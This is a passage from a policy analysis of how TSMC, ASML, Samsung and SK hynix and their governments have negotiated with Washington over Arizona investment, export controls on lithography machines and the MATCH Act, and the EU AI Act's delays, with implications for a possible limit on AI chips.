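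This agreement is consistent with all three views of who leads. Taipei obtained tariff relief for the whole economy largely in exchange for investments TSMC had already promised, which suggests that the state used its national champion skilfully. TSMC got tariff exemptions from a negotiation that its government conducted. Neither would have been bargaining over chip tariffs if Washington had not threatened to impose them.

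The amounts TSMC has committed support the Washington-led view, though not conclusively. It had promised $65 billion for Arizona before Trump's return and has added $200 billion since. But customers also wanted more American capacity, and demand for AI chips rose sharply at the same time. According to TSMC's annual report, companies based in North America provided 75% of its revenue in 2025. TSMC might have built much of this capacity without any threat, but probably not all of it, or so soon.

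The latest $100 billion of that, for plants that will make chips at 2 nanometres and below, came in July 2026. Trump had spoken of it about two weeks earlier, and Kung, by then economics minister, left it to the company to confirm, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). He did so even though he had legal power over the investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presented the pledge as a result of the January agreement. Wei has usually credited his customers instead, and each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own explanation.

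Taipei has yet to decide on most of this money. Its economics ministry approves TSMC's transfers to Arizona in instalments. Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026) reports that the ministry cleared $44 billion between December 2020 and September 2026, about a sixth of the $265 billion. The most recent instalment, $20 billion in July, was the sixth for the United States and nearly as large as the first five together. The ministry could in principle slow the rest or attach conditions, but each approval makes the next one harder to refuse, because half-finished plants, American customers and a trade agreement come to depend on it.

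TSMC is now looking beyond Arizona. Wei said when announcing its results on 15 October 2026, "We sent the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation", and added that the company was still deliberating. *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (Chan, 2026) reports that he was responding to requests for more capacity from most of TSMC's large American customers. TSMC is also discussing a role in Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk plans in Texas. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant of its own there. Musk had written that his side would build and run the factory and that TSMC might at most sublease part of it. Taipei also has an interest in Wei's condition, because TSMC's methods are less likely to leak to a competitor from a plant it runs itself.

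One possible site is Sherman, north of Dallas. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman*, reported that Texas development documents describe a proposed $45 billion investment in two plants by an unnamed manufacturer. If TSMC goes ahead in Texas, the economics ministry will have another chance to refuse, reduce or delay an investment, though nothing since 2020 suggests that it will.

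### Electricity, water and land

In Taiwan, TSMC depends on the state for electricity, water and land, which it cannot buy elsewhere. It needs a great deal of all three, and Taiwanese industry has complained for years about shortages.

Electricity is the most difficult issue. S&P Global Ratings projected in 2024 that TSMC could account for nearly a quarter of Taiwan's consumption by 2030. The company wants a reliable supply, and more renewable power because its customers ask for it. It has not obtained cheap power. From 2022 the state utility, Taipower, raised prices for large industrial users several times while sparing households most of the increase. In October 2024 TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the price it paid for electricity in Taiwan had doubled within a few years and would soon be higher than anywhere else it operated. If the government simply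 followed TSMC, it would have asked voters to pay more of the bill. But TSMC could easily afford the increase, so losing on price probably did not matter much to it.

The governing Democratic Progressive Party had long promised a "nuclear-free homeland", and on 17 May 2025 Taiwan's last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant in the south, shut down when its licence expired. A few days earlier, the opposition majority in the legislature had changed the law to let reactors run for up to 20 years longer. In a referendum that August, about 4.3 million people voted to restart Maanshan and 1.5 million voted against, but the measure failed because it needed roughly 5 million votes in favour. Taipower has since been working towards a possible restart.

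Some business leaders campaigned for reactors. The most prominent was Tung Tzu-hsien, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Pegatron, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also urged Taiwan to invest in nuclear power. TSMC was more guarded and mostly asked for a stable supply without saying where it should come from. Because TSMC did not openly fight the closure, it is weak evidence that the state can overrule the company. But it does show that the governing party was willing to keep a promise to its supporters while the power needs of Taiwan's most important company were growing fast. If TSMC led and the government followed, ministers would probably have worried about the company's supply and extended the licence without being asked.

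The government has helped TSMC most with water. During the severe drought of 2021, it stopped irrigation on a large part of the island's farmland so that homes and factories, including TSMC's, would have enough water, and it paid the farmers for their lost crops. Factories also had to use less water, and TSMC brought some in by lorry, but production was hardly affected.

TSMC has been less successful with land. It had planned to expand into a new section of the science park at Longtan, south-west of Taipei, but the park needed to acquire a large area of private land, and residents protested. TSMC dropped the plan in October 2023. Officials helped it find other sites, so it did not lose the planned capacity. They had also helped it find a site in Kaohsiung, where it was already building on the grounds of a former state oil refinery.

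The farmers and the residents of Longtan were both asked to give something up for the chip industry. The farmers lost a harvest and were paid for it, but the residents stood to lose their homes and land permanently. Like South Korea's unions in the dispute over working hours, the residents were a clearly defined group with a great deal at stake, and they prevailed over a company with far more economic weight.

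Tax has caused less trouble, as it did in Seoul. Since 2023 the same Industrial Innovation Act has let companies at the centre of international supply chains deduct 25% of their research spending and 5% of their spending on advanced equipment from their tax bills, within limits. TSMC was the most obvious beneficiary. The act contains both the government's main benefit to TSMC and its main power to restrain the company, and so far the benefit has affected TSMC more.

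When TSMC announced its latest $100 billion investment in Arizona in July 2026, the cabinet promised to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, but also said it was securing land, water and electricity for the company, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). TSMC plans 13 more plants on the island. The prospect of growth abroad seems to influence the government much as it did in the Netherlands. TSMC does not have to threaten to leave, because every announcement about Arizona gives ministers a reason to make building in Taiwan easier.

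### The silicon shield

Besides taxes and dividends, Taiwan's government has a security reason to protect TSMC. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. In theory, Taiwan's chip industry gives Washington a reason to defend the island and also deters Beijing directly, because a war that stopped Taiwan's factories would badly damage China's own electronics industry.

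TSMC and the Taiwanese state have different interests in where chips are made. TSMC's shareholders would be safer with factories on several continents, because a war or an earthquake would then not destroy the whole business. According to the shield theory, Taiwan is safer if its factories cannot be replaced elsewhere. The N-2 rule makes most sense as an attempt to protect Taiwan's interest. That interest also helps to explain why ministers who did not resist how much TSMC was spending abroad became stricter about which technology it could move there.

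Sceptics doubt how far Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack. Beijing regards Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, and a leadership prepared to fight a war with the United States might not be put off by a chip shortage. Beijing also has less to lose than it once did, because American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI processors out of China. Customers based there provided only 9% of the company's revenue in 2025.

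Another objection is that the United States was committed to Taiwan's security decades before TSMC existed, for reasons of geography and alliance politics that would remain without the company. And the more Washington sees its dependence on Taiwan's chips as a danger, the more likely it is to look for other suppliers, as it is doing in Arizona, which would weaken the shield.

The factories could even add to the danger. In *Broken Nest* (2021), two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, suggested that Taiwan and the United States deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. Taiwanese officials have never welcomed the idea. It implies that in a crisis some of Taiwan's friends might see its most valuable industry mainly as something to keep out of Chinese hands.

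Officials reply that the shield will not disappear soon. Kung said in July 2026 that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan despite the expansion in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Trump has claimed that the United States will have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by 2028, which experts call impossible. Focus Taiwan also reported that Raymond Greene, the senior American diplomat in Taipei, argued that Taiwan would remain central to the industry, noting that its chip output was on course to rise from about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 to NT$8.4 trillion in 2026. So far the industry has grown quickly both in Taiwan and abroad, so the government has not had to choose between them.

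A pause on frontier AI might end the protection that Taiwan is thought to get from its chip industry, known as the "silicon shield". But a pause that stopped only the largest training runs would hardly change it. On this theory, Taiwan is protected because TSMC's customers have no other supplier, and a ban on training would not give them one. Much of TSMC's business also does not depend on training, and smartphone chips alone brought in 29% of its revenue in 2025.

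The effect of a limit on chip production is harder to judge, because it could weaken or strengthen the shield. With lower demand, the plants in Arizona might cover most of what the United States still needed, and Taiwan would matter less to it. But lower demand would also remove much of the reason to keep building in Arizona and Texas, so more of the world's capacity would stay in Taiwan. The outcome would depend on which factories the agreement cut back first. Taiwan's government would therefore care at least as much about how any cut was divided between Taiwan and the United States as about its size, whereas TSMC, which would own the plants in both places, would care mainly about the total.

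If the sceptics are right, such a limit would cost Taiwan only income, and money could compensate for it. Officials who believe in the shield would also see a loss of protection, and would want something TSMC has no use for, such as arms deliveries or a firmer American commitment to defend the island.

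## How far a chip company and its government can resist Washington together

TSMC and Taiwan's government have avoided an open quarrel with Washington over where TSMC builds its factories. Sales to China have caused more friction. ASML and the Dutch government have argued with Washington over these sales since 2018, and Samsung, SK hynix and the South Korean government have done so more quietly since 2022. In most of these disputes the company and its government were on the same side, so the outcomes indicate how much they can win together.

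### How American law applies to a Dutch machine

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which US exports need a licence. It also claims authority over many goods that companies in other countries make and sell.

One basis for American jurisdiction over a foreign-made product is its American content. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divides the value of the American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination by the value of the finished product. For China, the usual threshold is 25%. If a €60 million lithography machine contains €12 million of such parts, the share is 20%, so American law does not cover the machine on this basis. If BIS lowers the threshold for that type of machine to zero, a single controlled part is enough to bring the machine under American law, however little the part cost.

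The other basis is the foreign direct product rule, which applies regardless of value. It can cover a foreign product made with certain American technology or software, or with equipment derived from that technology. The rule dates from 1959, but it was little known outside the trade until 2020, when BIS applied it to chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, which makes its chips with American tools, stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei had been its second-largest customer.

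BIS can also restrict what people do. In October 2022 it barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

A company that defied the direct product rule could in theory lose access to American technology, face fines and forfeit assets, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* ASML could not build its machines without American technology, since it makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. But Washington could hardly cut ASML off, because Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants all need those machines. American officials have therefore usually tried to persuade the Dutch government to write a similar rule, which gives the Dutch bargaining power.

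### EUV machines, 2018–2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had spent months trying to stop the sale. The Commerce Department found that the machine's American content was below 25%, so it could not simply forbid the export. Instead, American officials shared intelligence with the Dutch and raised the matter with Prime Minister Rutte. The licence expired in mid-2019 and the Dutch government did not renew it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes this as a last-minute block under heavy American pressure.

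Washington got everything it wanted here, although its legal means were weaker than in any later dispute. ASML protested little in public and said only that it was waiting for a licence. It had other buyers for its EUV machines, and the Dutch defence ministry had security concerns of its own. The Hague and ASML therefore had less reason to resist than they would have later, when large existing sales were at stake.

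### Immersion DUV, 2022–2024

The most capable DUV machines use immersion, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China and asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and the Dutch government announced its planned controls on 8 March.

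The same day, ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) told investors that the controls would cover only the "most advanced" immersion machines. ASML said it had not received an exact definition, but took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and its successors. It expected no material effect on its financial forecasts. The regulation that took effect in September matched ASML's reading. This boundary suited the company, though the government may have chosen it simply because it made technical sense.

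The boundary depends on overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine aligns each layer of a chip with the one below. The Dutch rule covered immersion machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. In October 2023 BIS extended American control to machines accurate to 2.4 nanometres if they had any American content and were going to advanced Chinese plants. This added two older ASML models that the Dutch rule did not cover.

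BIS exempted the machines from the zero threshold if the exporting country put them on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in September 2024, giving up its narrower controls but regaining authority over the exports. The change was mostly administrative for ASML, which went back to applying to Dutch officials for its licences instead of American ones.

The Dutch government also gave way on some deliveries it had already licensed. ASML had licences to ship certain controlled machines until the end of 2023, but the government partly withdrew one licence shortly before it expired. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for this.

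Even so, the narrower scope preserved large sales. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, several times the budget of Project Beethoven. They have since used such machines to make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more defects. Huawei's AI processors depend on this method, so the sales that the Dutch and ASML preserved allowed much of what Washington had hoped to prevent.

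### Servicing, from 2024

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, which argues for tighter controls, points out that lithography machines need regular calibration, software updates and spare parts to keep running. A ban on servicing, unlike a ban on sales, would therefore affect machines that China already owns.

In April 2024 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, travelled to the Netherlands to ask for limits on servicing. That summer, according to Bloomberg, American officials warned allies that they might otherwise use the direct product rule. But when BIS expanded the rule in December, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls. The Dutch government extended its controls to measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said that the Biden administration had "pushed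 very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump. He also said that the Netherlands and the United States were "aligned" on China (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025).

The Dutch government requires licences for some parts and services but has never imposed the general ban that American hawks want. By December 2026 it had resisted for more than two and a half years, under two American presidents. This is the best evidence in the Dutch record against the Washington-led view. But BIS could have imposed a ban at any time through the direct product rule and chose not to, so American restraint also helps explain the delay.

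### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would take much of that choice away from BIS. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate on 2 April 2026. It would extend controls to all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*. It would also cover every plant run by the Chinese chip companies CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The Senate bill as introduced (U.S. Congress) calls for allies to require licences for exporting to those plants and servicing equipment there, "with a policy of denying such license".

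Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls through the direct product rule. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* says this would work like a near-zero content threshold, since nearly every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American technology.

Estimates of the cost to ASML depend on what they count. IO+ puts servicing revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but says up to $9 billion of Chinese sales could be at risk in total. JPMorgan expects ASML to lose about 10% of its revenue in 2028, according to Yeh An-ting's *US Congress pushes MATCH Act to widen chip-equipment ban* (2026, in Chinese).

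ASML and the bill's sponsors both expect China to try to replace the company's machines, but they disagree about what would speed this up. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on sales would make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. Either could be right, but ASML would benefit from Dassen's argument even if it were false.

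The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decisions. It prefers to judge licences case by case and wants to keep control of its own export policy, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took this argument to Washington on 23 June 2026, when he met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. It was Dutch ministers' second visit over the bill in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Sjoerdsma told Bloomberg that it was "exceptional" for him to lobby Congress, and that the Netherlands wanted to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands but would do so voluntarily.

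On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. The country had attended the launch in December 2025 but waited until it could join alongside the European Commission. According to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would convince Congress that the existing restrictions were enough.

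Resistance from ASML and the Dutch government did not stop the MATCH Act from advancing. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September Dutch Prime Minister Jetten still said he was confident of a compromise (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*). In November the act gained support after press reports about suspected Chinese spying around Nvidia, a matter unrelated to ASML.

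The Dutch then looked for help elsewhere. By the end of November Jetten was calling the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planning to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He criticised it again beside President Macron in Paris on 2 December. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Two days later, The Hague Insider reported that Jetten had announced a direct appeal of his own (2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected. According to Yeh, a senior European official said the White House had replied only that the bill was an initiative of Congress.

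On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add them to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not voted as of 5 December. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) predicted a vote in mid-December, with almost no chance of rejection as long as the measures stayed in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

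The opponents did win one change. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced the outright ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission. How much this helps ASML depends on how BIS handles applications. If officials follow the policy of denial in the original Senate text, the licence requirement will in effect be a ban. If they decide case by case, ASML would get roughly the system that The Hague has asked for, but under American rather than Dutch control.

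Even if the bill passes, the Dutch government can bargain during the 150 days. Senator Ricketts's office says that Commerce must act if allies "cannot demonstrate progress", so a government that has adopted part of the package might be able to ask for more time. Obeying the US would also expose ASML to Chinese penalties, because Beijing adopted decrees this year against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

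### ASML's China sales and the public figures

Many governments publish figures on the exports they license of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In early 2025 Reuters reported that the Dutch government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its public figures on dual-use exports. ASML is the only Dutch maker of lithography machines, so a national total for them would nearly reveal the company's orders.

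ASML reports the size of its business in China every quarter, and it made up 19% of system sales in the first quarter of 2026. But outsiders could not work out from the official figures how much of that trade the government treated as sensitive and had approved. ASML knows this from its applications and the ministry knows it from its files, and the two discuss export controls every two weeks. Members of parliament had less information for judging whether the government was too generous to ASML or too obedient to Washington.

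The omission shows the government putting a company's privacy ahead of public scrutiny of a security policy. It does not show that ASML dictated the omission, since commercial confidentiality is an ordinary reason to withhold such data. An agreement to limit chip production would require the government to put scrutiny ahead of company privacy, because foreign inspectors would want to know how many machines ASML had shipped and to whom.

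### Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China

The US export controls of October 2022 also applied to foreign-owned plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants accounted for a large share of each company's output and needed a steady supply of American tools and parts.

Seoul and the companies argued that a disruption would damage the world's memory supply, including supplies to American buyers. BIS gave them a one-year exemption before the rules could affect the plants. In October 2023 it replaced this with "validated end-user" status, which had no end date and let the plants receive approved equipment without separate licences. The status did not cover EUV machines. Reuters had reported in November 2021 that American objections threatened SK hynix's plan to use them in Wuxi, and the company has never installed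 one there.

The indefinite permission lasted little more than two years. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that the permission would end on 31 December. President Lee had met Trump at the White House four days earlier, and that summer Seoul had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Neither the meeting nor the promise protected the exemption. BIS said it would license what the companies needed to keep their existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

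After months of talks, the United States approved a year's worth of equipment for each company at the end of December, so the companies did not have to apply for every shipment. Production continued uninterrupted. But yearly approval lets Washington ask for something new at each renewal, and makes it risky for the companies to plan further ahead.

Seoul did worse on two other requests. Companies that took American chip subsidies had to limit the growth of their advanced capacity in China to 5% over ten years. South Korea asked for 10%, but the final rule of September 2023 kept the 5% limit. When BIS restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, South Korea had no exemption like the Dutch one, partly because it had no comparable controls of its own. Regulating its own companies in advance can therefore give a country more freedom from American rules.

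Seoul was firmer when Washington had no law to rely on. In April 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that the White House wanted South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK hynix from filling the gap if China restricted purchases from Micron. China imposed restrictions in May. A Korean vice-minister said the decision was up to the companies, which avoided a confrontation and left the companies free to sell.

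### Delay, narrower rules and few refusals

| American demand | Delay | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No EUV machines for China | about a year | Full ban |
| Controls on the newest immersion DUV machines | 11 months | Dutch licensing |
| Controls on two older immersion models | about a year under Dutch law, none under American law | Dutch licensing |
| End to servicing in China | more than 30 months | No general ban; Congress about to vote |
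| Controls on equipment for Korean plants in China | more than three years | Annual approval without expansion or upgrades |

When a chip company and its government resisted Washington together, they usually won a delay and a narrower rule, and the Koreans also won exemptions. They have seldom refused an American demand permanently. Washington kept renewing its demands and recovered most of what it had first conceded. In that respect, the record supports the Washington-led view.

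The delays suggest that a chip company and its government can gain a great deal by negotiating with Washington, even if the company eventually loses. The Korean companies got three years of uninterrupted production in Xi'an and Wuxi, and ASML got billions in DUV sales. The companies may not have won all of this themselves, since American officials also wanted stable memory prices and allied goodwill. A company's size relative to its national economy does not seem to explain who did best. The Korean companies are much larger by that measure than ASML, yet SK hynix could not get an EUV machine into Wuxi. ASML's advantage was that Washington needed Dutch officials to control a product nobody else makes.

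### Whether the pattern would hold for a pause

Washington could use the same legal tools to enforce a limit on chips. BIS has used the content threshold and the direct product rule mainly against China, but it could in principle require licences for machines going to Taiwan or South Korea. ASML would still find it hard to build machines without American parts. If Washington wanted a limit on new chip plants, The Hague could probably delay and narrow it but not block it for long.

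Dutch critics point out that Washington keeps making exceptions for its own firms. According to IO+, Washington let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips in China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. A pause that also bound American companies such as Nvidia and Intel would remove this complaint, which is one of the strongest the Dutch have, and make it harder for The Hague to call the rule coercive.

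But those companies would then have a reason to fight the rule. Under export controls, American toolmakers that have already lost Chinese customers benefit when ASML loses them too, and the MATCH Act's sponsors present it as a way to treat both alike. A limit on chips would instead hurt both American and foreign suppliers. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep an earlier export-control measure out of the defence bill. Faisal reported that, according to Senator Jim Banks, Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. ASML, Samsung and TSMC might achieve more by helping such a campaign before Washington settled its position than their governments could afterwards.

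The companies would also have more to lose from a limit on chip production. When ASML gave up some Chinese sales, demand from its other customers was growing faster than it could build machines. A production limit would reduce demand from those customers as well, so ASML's past compliance is a poor guide to how hard it would resist one.

Delay would damage a pause more than it has damaged export controls. Chinese chipmakers used the months before each new rule to stock up on machines, which are still running. If AI companies had a year's warning of a limit on chips, they could stock up too and train on the extra processors for years. Negotiators could reduce the incentive by counting all chips delivered after the first announcement toward the limit, but the chip companies' governments would have to agree to hand over the sales records.

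The terms BIS gave the Korean-owned plants in China could serve as a model for a chip limit, since they allow existing production to continue but forbid expansion and upgrades. Samsung and SK hynix could accept these terms in Xi'an and Wuxi because they were free to build their next factories in South Korea. A worldwide limit on the same terms would block those factories too.

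## What the chip companies have asked for on AI rules

The disputes over China concern what chip companies may sell, which the AI laws now in force in the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan barely address. These laws put duties mainly on companies that develop AI or use it in sensitive settings, so they affect ASML, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC chiefly as users of AI or makers of products that contain it. The four therefore have much less reason to fight over AI law than over export licences. ASML made the clearest request to change such a law.

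### ASML and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its high-risk rules cover AI in areas such as hiring, policing, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The parts of the act that come closest to regulating frontier AI require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

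On 3 July 2025, a month before the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect, dozens of European business leaders published an open letter to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The EU AI Champions Initiative's list of signatories includes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet. The letter urged the Commission "to propose a two-year 'clock-stop' on the AI Act" covering both the general-purpose rules and those for high-risk AI systems. The signatories said they supported "simplified and practical regulation", so they accepted the law but wanted it delayed and made less demanding.

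The letter's 58 signatories came from many industries besides chips, and included executives from Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, a sugar producer and a jigsaw puzzle maker. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in the French AI developer Mistral, leads the initiative behind the letter, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also signed. The rules on general-purpose AI models would bind Mistral directly. ASML develops no such models, and the rules on AI built into machines were more relevant to it, but by signing, ASML's Fouquet also asked the EU to postpone its rules for the most powerful models.

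The Commission at first refused a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The final vote in the European Parliament, in June 2026, was 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the date for general-purpose models comes from the law firm CMS.

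| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | none |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The companies got much of the extra time they wanted for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. The same amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, more power over those developers (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). European legislators may guard the rules on powerful AI more closely than the rest. Another possible reason is that the general-purpose rules were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, and withdrawing a duty is harder than postponing one.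 Developers also had some time before enforcement, which a Commission spokesman told Kroet (2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*) would start only in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

Critics disagree about how much the amendments weakened the act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who thinks the act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels mainly bought itself time. According to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), digital-rights groups think the EU's wider deregulation drive goes too far, while industry finds it too slow.

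The amendments also take machinery off the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules, and leave AI requirements for machines to later legislation. This could matter more to ASML than the delay. In addition, the amendments clarify that AI which only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as a safety component. ASML wants to put more AI into its lithography machines, so it would probably welcome both changes.

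### Who else wanted the delay

ASML was late to the campaign to delay the EU AI Act. Poland had floated a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission had said that month that it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Google and others were separately asking for more time to comply with the code of practice for general-purpose models. US Vice President JD Vance had added to the pressure in February by attacking the EU's "excessive" regulation, according to SpaceDaily.

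The delay also had a practical justification. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the act. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the amendments to both these problems and "sustained industry pressure."

ASML certainly asked for a delay, but there is little sign that its request made a difference. Dür's warning about comparing what a group wanted with what it got applies here, because the Commission was already considering a pause and the signatories welcomed those discussions in their letter. The result would probably have been the same without Fouquet's signature. ASML's advocacy report for 2025 does not mention AI law, perhaps because the subject was a low priority for the company or because the report is too general to cover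 it.

The letter went to Brussels because most AI law for the Netherlands is made there. ASML's influence in The Hague matters less there, since the Dutch government is one of 27 in the Council. But national governments issue export licences, so a limit on chipmaking machines would return much of the decision to the ministers ASML already meets every quarter.

### ASML's stake in Mistral

Two months after the letter, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%, which gave it a direct interest in how the EU regulates AI developers. ASML (2025) said it would explore using Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which lets ASML advise on strategy and technology but gives it no control. Deals of this size usually take months to arrange, so the two companies may already have been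 talking when their chief executives signed the letter.

Mistral's value has nearly doubled since then. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists ASML among the existing investors that put in more money. Allowing for the new shares, ASML's original stake would be worth roughly €2 billion. ASML reported a net profit of €4.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the value of that stake, so it would be odd for the company to risk its main business to protect Mistral.

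ASML's stake in Mistral gives it a reason to care about the details of AI rules. Lighter duties for general-purpose models would save Mistral money. A slowdown could help or hurt the company, depending on its terms. Mistral trails the leading American laboratories, so a rule that held back only the most advanced models could help it catch up. But a ban on training above a low computing threshold, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues, would stop much of its work. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Mistral plans to spend part of the new money on frontier research. As a part-owner, ASML would therefore want a high threshold but would not necessarily oppose every limit.

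Samsung led the September round, investing in Mistral for the first time. The round was co-led by the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, notes that manufacturers led Mistral's last two rounds and connects this with the company's promise that customers will control the systems their AI runs on. Mistral now has public money as well as investment from ASML and Samsung. If the EU one day defends Mistral against an international limit, it may do so to protect its own investment and to gain independence from American AI, regardless of what the chip companies say.

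ASML and Mistral have continued to lobby together. On 5 May 2026, Fouquet and Mensch published a joint article with the heads of Airbus, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in newspapers in eight countries. In the version posted by ASML (2026), they asked for digital rules that work as "agile guardrails" rather than detailed requirements, and for industrial AI to be free of overlapping constraints. Reuters' *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026) noted that talks on the AI Act were about to resume. Negotiators reached a provisional deal two days later, much too soon for the article to have greatly influenced it, although the deal's exemption for machinery is the kind of thing the companies wanted.

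The article does not discuss frontier AI or its dangers, but its principle that Europe should "not regulate ahead of innovation" would be hard to reconcile with a pause, because the case for a pause is that governments must act before developers build a dangerous system. ASML's chief executive may never have considered this conflict, since the examples around the principle concern factories and data. The companies have nonetheless given European ministers an argument against a pause. They also tell those ministers that more than 957,000 jobs and over €40 billion a year in research spending are at stake, which makes the article an example of the structural power Lindblom described.

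### South Korea's AI Basic Act

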